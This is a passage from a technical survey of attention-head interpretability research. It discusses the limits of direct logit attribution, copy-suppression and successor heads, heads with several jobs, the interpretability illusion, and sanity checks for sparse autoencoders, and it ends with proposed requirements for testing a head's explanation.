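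*READ* (Trędowicz, Kubaty and colleagues, October 2026) studied VideoMamba, a video classifier that is a state-space model rather than a transformer but also normalises its stream before the final classification. It estimated that the part of the classifier's direction that lies along the stream, and so responds only to the stream's length, made up 32 to 44 percent of that direction. The percentage depends on the angle between the stream and the output vectors, and there is no particular reason to expect the same value in a language model.

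To fix this, Trędowicz and colleagues replace the output vector with a gradient. At any point, the gradient of the normalised logit is perpendicular to the stream, so a small change in the stream's length gets no credit. But real contributions aren't small. In VideoMamba, the median block moves the stream by 24 percent of its length, and the first block moves it by 97 percent. They therefore average the gradient along the straight line from the stream before a block to the stream after it.

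Whether a parallel vector should get credit depends partly on how credit is defined. If two heads each write (3.5, 0.5) and together make up the whole stream, removing either one alone changes nothing, but removing both eliminates the answer. The averaged gradient would assign nearly all the credit to whichever head wrote first.

### Why changes in probability don't add up

Logit shares at least add up to the logit, but the changes in probability caused by single heads have no useful sum because softmax is not linear.

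In a model with a vocabulary of two tokens, two heads might each add 2 to the right token's logit lead over the wrong one. With both heads, the lead is 4 and the right token has a probability of 98 percent. Removing either head leaves a lead of 2 and a probability of 88 percent, a loss of 10 points. Removing both leaves a probability of 50 percent, a loss of 48 points. Each head looks unimportant when removed alone because the other keeps the probability high.

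Lu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *TPA*, ran into this problem while building a detector for false statements by chatbots. They wanted to divide an attention layer's change in probability, ΔP, among its heads. They used each head's contribution z to the token's logit:

share of head h = ΔP × exp(z_h) / Σ_k exp(z_k)

The shares add up to ΔP only because the formula is built that way. Suppose a layer with two heads raises the token's probability by 10 points, and the heads contribute 2 and −1 to its logit. Their shares are 9.5 and 0.5 points, so the head that lowered the logit gets a positive share. The shares therefore don't measure what each head did, though they may be good enough as inputs to a detector.

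### Both measurements on one circuit

In *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (November 2026), Gao and Gao applied both direct attribution and interventions to the same task. They gave Qwen3-4B, SmolLM3-3B and Llama-3.2-3B a list of example sentences with invented labels, such as "foo" for pleasant events and "bar" for unpleasant ones, followed by a new sentence to label. They scored each answer by its margin, the log-probability of the right label minus that of the wrong one.

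In Qwen, about twenty heads in the middle layers store the class of each example at its label. About ninety "reader" heads, mostly in layers 21 to 29, then attend from the end of the prompt to the labels whose class matches the new sentence, and carry those labels to the end of the prompt. Heads in the last six layers, the "copiers", turn the result into logits. Other heads suppress the most recent label.

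Replacing the new sentence with one of the other class lowered Qwen's margin by 1.33 nats. The direct contributions of all components account for the margin to within 0.05 nats on average, so this swing can be split among them. The last six attention layers contributed −1.12 and layers 21 to 29 only −0.36, while the late MLPs pushed back with +0.25. The direct swing is spread over many heads:

| Model | Heads that carry half of the direct swing | Heads that carry 80 percent |
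|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 14 | 46 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 8 | 45 |

When Gao and Gao patched the attention outputs of layers 21 to 29 from the run with the other sentence into the original run, a transfer they call a handoff, the margin fell by 1.10 nats. That is 83 percent of the swing, compared with 27 percent by direct attribution. The figures differ because direct attribution assigns each part of the answer to the last component that wrote it, while handoffs trace it to the component it came from. The two sets of percentages can't be added together, because the same information passes through the readers and then the copiers.

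The largest discrepancy involves two heads in layers 22 and 23 that identify the class of the new sentence. Patching only these heads moved the margin by 0.53 nats, or 40 percent of the swing. When the researchers held the queries of all later attention layers at their original values, the effect fell to 0.04 nats. Almost all of the heads' effect therefore comes from changing where later heads attend, which direct attribution doesn't measure.

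Gao and Gao also traced the routes out of the readers. They changed the class of one example sentence, inserted the outputs of twenty readers from that run, and then stopped the late layers from responding. These are the changes in the margin for rare words as labels, in nats:

| Model | Readers patched | Late attention inputs also held | Late attention and MLP inputs also held |
|---|---|---|---|
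| Qwen3-4B | −1.08 | −0.81 | −0.39 |
| SmolLM3-3B | −2.16 | −1.38 | −0.79 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −0.86 | −1.02 | −1.09 |

In Qwen and SmolLM3, a little over a third of the readers' effect remains when the late layers can't respond. This may overstate the direct effect in Qwen, because components below layer 30 could still respond. In Llama, preventing the late layers from responding removed none of the effect, so the readers there don't depend on those layers to relay it. The direct effect may therefore summarize a head's whole effect well in one model and poorly in another, even when the heads have the same function.

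Direct shares were also a doubtful guide to the effects of ablation in the last layers, where few later components remain to respond. From the shares, Gao and Gao predicted that removing the seven copiers with the largest direct contributions would reduce a 0.68-nat margin by 0.3 to 0.5 nats. The margin fell by 0.16 nats, with a 95 percent interval from a loss of 0.56 to a gain of 0.24, so the test can't distinguish the predicted reduction from no effect.

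## Whether a head has one job and its explanation holds on new text

Researchers usually choose a label such as "name mover" after studying a head on a single task, so the label doesn't establish that the head has one fixed job. On other text, a name mover might copy words that aren't names, or do something other than copying. Franco and colleagues found that even within the John and Mary task, one name mover receives different signals depending on which name comes first.

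### Copy suppression

Some labels are too narrow. Wang and colleagues called head 7 in layer 10 of GPT-2 Small a negative name mover because it lowers the logit of the right name. In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) studied the same head on OpenWebText, a public imitation of GPT-2's training data, and found that names are only a special case of what it suppresses. They call the general behavior copy suppression. For example, after "All's fair in love and", earlier layers predict another "love". The head attends from "and" back to "love" and lowers its logit, which makes the correct "war" more probable.

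The weights fit this account. For 84.7 percent of the vocabulary, a token's own logit is among the ten that the head lowers most when it reads that token. The researchers also used each token's unembedding vector as a query, to represent a prediction of that token. For 95.7 percent of tokens, the best-matching key was that of the same token. The match was much weaker when the query was the token's embedding after the first MLP. This suggests that the head was not simply matching similar vectors, which was a possibility because GPT-2 uses one matrix for embedding and unembedding.

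For the main test, they deleted everything in the head's output that copy suppression doesn't describe. From each source token, they kept only the part of the output that lowers that token's own logit. They also kept only the 5 percent of source tokens that the model was predicting most strongly at that point, according to the logit lens, and replaced the contributions of the rest with averages. They scored the explanation by

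share explained = 1 − D(only the described part kept) / D(whole direct effect replaced by its average)

where D is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's normal predictions and its altered ones. The result was 76.9 percent. It was higher, at 88.1 percent, on the 1 percent of tokens where removing the head's direct effect changed the predictions most.

This is strong evidence for a main job on ordinary text, but the percentage can overstate how much of the head's effect the explanation captures. For small changes, the divergence grows roughly with the square of the change in the logits, so an explanation that captured only half of every change would still score about 75 percent. The test also uses the head's real attention weights for the tokens it keeps, so it doesn't explain how strongly the head responds, as McDougall and colleagues acknowledge. It covers only the direct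 effect, although most of this head's effect on the loss is direct.

Copy suppression also explains 39 percent of the self-repair by later heads in the John and Mary task. When the name movers are missing, the model predicts the copied name less strongly, so the negative heads suppress it less. In GPT-2 Medium, the test of queries and keys identified two of the three heads that most favour the wrong name. The evidence was weaker in Pythia models.

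### Successor heads

Gould, Ong and colleagues (2023), in *Successor Heads*, found heads in many models that turn "Monday" into "Tuesday" and "1" into "2". They took tokens from eight kinds of sequence, including numbers, days, months and letters, and used a head's weights to score the possible outputs for each token, as MAPS does. A head passes for "Monday" if "Tuesday" gets a higher score than any other day. It counts as a successor head if it passes for more than half of the tokens.

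Such heads appear in GPT-2, Pythia and Llama-2 models with 31 million to 12 billion parameters. The test is more lenient than the relation score in MAPS because each answer is compared only with tokens from its own sequence. A head could promote an unrelated word outside the sequence far more than "Tuesday" and still pass.

The heads seem to apply a shared rule instead of eight separate lists. In Pythia-1.4B, Gould and colleagues found directions shared by tokens whose positions in their sequences end in the same digit, such as "2", "32" and "February". When they removed the direction for 5 from "fifth" and added the one for 7, the successor head favoured "eighth" over the other ordinals. Edits that raised the digit worked in 89 percent of cases for the numbers 20 to 29 and 53 percent for months. Edits that lowered it worked much less well, and the method failed for days and letters.

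To see what the Pythia head does on ordinary text, the researchers replaced its direct effect with an average on 128 passages and sorted the tokens that became harder to predict. Successors accounted for 38.2 percent of the head's benefit, so the successor test covers less than half of what the head is useful for. About a third came from copying, predicting an item beyond the next one in a sequence, and completing acronyms, such as "MT" after "Microsoft Test Manager (". The remaining 28.7 percent fitted none of these categories.

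### How many heads have several jobs

In *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) trained a sparse autoencoder on the output of each attention layer in GPT-2 Small. For each of the model's 144 heads, they inspected the ten features with the largest share of their weights in that head. All ten features were closely related in only 14 heads. They concluded that about 90 percent of the heads have at least two jobs.

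That estimate depends on what counts as one job, and people can miss what ten features have in common. The researchers therefore tested two apparent jobs of head 2 in layer 10 without the autoencoder. One was copying digits, as in "Image 2/8" followed by "Image 5/8". The other was completing the random-looking end of a web address. When they removed each head in layer 10 separately, removing head 2 reduced performance the most on both tasks.

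It is unclear whether this gets worse in larger models. Kadem and Zheng write that heads appear to take on more functions as models grow. Elhelo and Geva found that heads combining different kinds of relation are less common in Llama-3.1 than in GPT-2 XL, but their list of 20 relations leaves out most of what heads do. *Scaling Attention Head Analysis via Gradient-Based Attribution in Context-Aware Machine Translation* (2026) found "general-purpose" heads in translation models with up to nine billion parameters. The same head could matter for different languages, translation problems and links between words.

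### Changing the prompts

An explanation can also fail on prompts that differ only slightly from those used to find it. Wang and colleagues concluded that the position signal in the John and Mary circuit probably encodes the distance between the two mentions of the repeated name. Kissane and colleagues found features that responded instead to whether the name first appeared before or after "and".

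To test this, they replaced the outputs of attention layers 5 and 6 at the repeated name with outputs from altered prompts. In one version they changed all the names and added text before the sentence and between the two mentions, but kept the order around "and". This preserved 93 percent of the logit difference, measured relative to zeroing the outputs. Changing only "and" to "alongside" preserved 43 percent. The original templates all join the names with "and", so more prompts from those templates could not have revealed that the word mattered.

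Heads labeled "induction heads" can also differ in how many matching tokens they need. In layer 5 of GPT-2 Small, head 5 completes a repeated phrase after one matching token, while head 1 usually needs two or more. Kissane and colleagues took real examples with longer matches and changed the text so that only one token matched. Head 1's average attention to the token that should come next fell from 0.55 to 0.05, while head 5's was still 0.43.

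In *Start Making Sense(s)*, Rivière and Trott (2025) designed their prompts to expose such differences. They looked for heads that attend from an ambiguous word to the word that settles its meaning, such as from "lamb" to "marinated" or "friendly". In a Pythia model with 14 million parameters, the head that did this most strongly gave the modifier 76 percent of its attention on average. But in "friendly sort of lamb", it attended mainly to "of", so it had mostly been attending to the previous token. Another head in the same layer still attended to "friendly". When a verb or another noun settled the meaning instead, the set of heads that attended to it was almost entirely different.

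In a model with 410 million parameters, several heads passed all of these tests, but disabling the attention of six of them had little effect. Rivière and Trott measured how well the model's vectors predicted people's judgements of whether two uses of a word are related. Disabling the six heads reduced the explained variance by only 0.001 more than disabling control heads from the same layers, and made no reliable difference in the best layer. In the small model, the extra loss was 0.03, out of a final explained variance of 0.15. A head's attention can therefore hold up on new text even if the head matters little for the task, perhaps because other heads do the same work.

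A head's attention patterns may also change when the model is retrained. In *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) trained 26 kinds of small language model repeatedly from different random starting points. They matched each head to the one with the most similar attention maps in the same layer of the other copies. In one eight-layer model, the average similarity was close to 1 in layer 1 but about 0.70 in layer 5. Training with a different form of weight decay made the heads more stable.

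Two heads with different functions can have similar attention maps if both attend mostly to the first token, so a similarity of 0.70 doesn't necessarily mean that two heads do the same thing. The study also didn't compare the heads' outputs. Still, it suggests that a label for a middle-layer head may apply to only one trained copy of a model, even if the same function exists somewhere in the other copies.

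### The interpretability illusion

Researchers often label a unit by looking for a common theme in the texts that activate it most. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) showed in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* that this theme can depend on the dataset. In a set of Quora questions, the sentences that most activated unit 221 in BERT's last layer were about the meanings of songs. In Wikipedia passages, the top sentences began with dates and described historical events. In novels, they described people taking documents or other objects out of pockets and briefcases. Anyone who used only one of these datasets would have found a clear pattern and given the unit a misleading label.

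Across four datasets, the researchers found an average of 2.5 different patterns per unit. Two annotators agreed that there was a pattern in 80 percent of the top-ten lists for single units, 82 percent of those for random directions and 14 percent of random sets of sentences. One reason random directions show patterns is that BERT places similar sentences close together, so the sentences furthest along almost any direction tend to resemble one another. Each dataset also occupies its own region of the space, so the pattern changes from one dataset to the next.

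The units that Bolukbasi and colleagues call neurons are coordinates of BERT's final vector, not MLP neurons. If those coordinates are arbitrary, they should look no more meaningful than random directions, which is what the study found. We can therefore infer little from this result about how many functions an MLP neuron or a head has. But it does show that a clear theme among top examples is weak evidence for any label, including a head's.

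Automatic descriptions have the same weakness. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models and on copies with random weights. A language model described each feature, then used the description to judge which tokens activate it. At 6.9 billion parameters, the accuracy scores for these judgments overlapped between the trained and random versions. The random networks' features tended to respond to one or a few tokens, so their descriptions could be accurate even though the network had learned nothing.

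*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) kept the trained model and randomised parts of the autoencoder instead. The partly randomised autoencoders scored 0.87 for interpretability and 0.73 for editing the model's behaviour, while normal ones scored 0.90 and 0.72. However, in one version, training could move each feature's direction until its cosine with its random starting direction fell to 0.8. A direction at that limit has a learned component of length 0.6, so it is far from purely random. The tests on artificial data give clearer evidence, because the researchers knew the true features. With realistic feature frequencies, three of four common designs found only 7 to 9 percent of those features, although they reconstructed about 71 percent of the variance.

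Interventions don't remove the problem entirely. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after a brain scan in which a standard analysis found responses to social photographs in a dead salmon. The paper cites work in which circuit discovery and other causal methods also produced explanations for random networks. It recommends applying each method to a randomised version of the model and checking that the finding is stronger in the original.

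### Heads in a vision transformer

Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, used random groups as a baseline for heads themselves. They studied ViT-B, an image classifier with 12 heads per layer. For each image, they estimated with integrated gradients how much each channel of an attention layer contributed to the predicted class, and added up the channels within each head. They then measured how unevenly the contributions were spread:

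sparsity = (√12 − sum of sizes / square root of the sum of squares) / (√12 − 1)

The score is 0 if all 12 heads contribute equally and 1 if only one contributes. The real heads scored slightly higher than random groups of channels, but the difference was well within the variation between images. Melander and colleagues concluded that the heads are minimally specialised.

This conclusion is too strong. The sparsity would be 0 if each of the 12 heads detected a different property and classifying each image required all 12, even though each head had one job, and it would be 1 if a single head did everything. The experiment shows that contributions to a classification aren't concentrated in a few heads, which is a reason to doubt that heads are the best units for studying this model. It doesn't test whether a head's function changes from image to image.

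Studies that begin with a list of functions, by contrast, find that few heads stand out. *Investigating The Functional Roles of Attention Heads in Vision Language Models* (2025) scored the heads of Qwen2.5-VL-7B on eight functions, and fewer than 7 percent scored above 0.9. Scores for different functions were only weakly correlated, so the functions seem to depend on partly different heads. *Cognitive Mirrors* (2025) also found that fewer than 7 percent of heads in Llama-3.1 8B passed its importance threshold for eight kinds of reasoning. These percentages depend on the chosen thresholds, and a head that stands out for one listed function may also perform functions that aren't on the list.

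### What a sound test requires

Barez and colleagues describe recent calls for interpretability research to make claims that are falsifiable and reproducible. For a head, the failures above suggest four requirements:

1. Test the explanation on text that played no part in forming it, including text from a different source.
2. Compare the head with random heads, preferably from the same layer. If 144 heads take a test that a head with no relevant function passes 5 percent of the time, about seven will pass by chance.
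3. Predict when the head will be inactive as well as when it will be active.
4. Change the part of the head's output that the explanation describes, and check that the model's behaviour changes as predicted. As Kadem and Zheng point out, removing a whole head that has several functions shows that it matters but not what it does.

The third requirement is easy to overlook because top examples contain only active cases. Suppose a description fits 10 percent of tokens and the head is active on 2 percent. Even if the description fits every active case, the head is inactive on four fifths of the tokens that fit it. Kissane and colleagues looked for such cases for a feature that predicts "board" when a phrase repeats. In a million tokens, they found 68 where the phrase repeated but the feature was inactive, often because the text gave a stronger reason to predict another word.

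Copy suppression comes closest to meeting these requirements, because McDougall and colleagues used ordinary text and kept only the part of the output that their explanation describes. Among the vocabulary methods, MAPS derives its labels from weights, so any text can serve as a new test. Elhelo and Geva also used random baselines. But MAPS fails the third requirement because it ignores the QK matrix, and the fourth because the experiments removed many whole heads at once.

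Neo and colleagues, who describe heads through neurons, meet the third requirement because GPT-4 had to predict both active and inactive heads. They only partly meet the first requirement, because all their new prompts strongly activated the neuron and their baseline used random neurons instead of random heads.

Dictionary methods most need better baselines, such as autoencoders with random features or ones trained on random networks. Kissane and colleagues confirmed several of their findings with new prompts and interventions. But most of their labels for the 144 heads come from people looking for themes in each feature's top examples. In BERT, people using this method found themes in random directions about as often as in real units.
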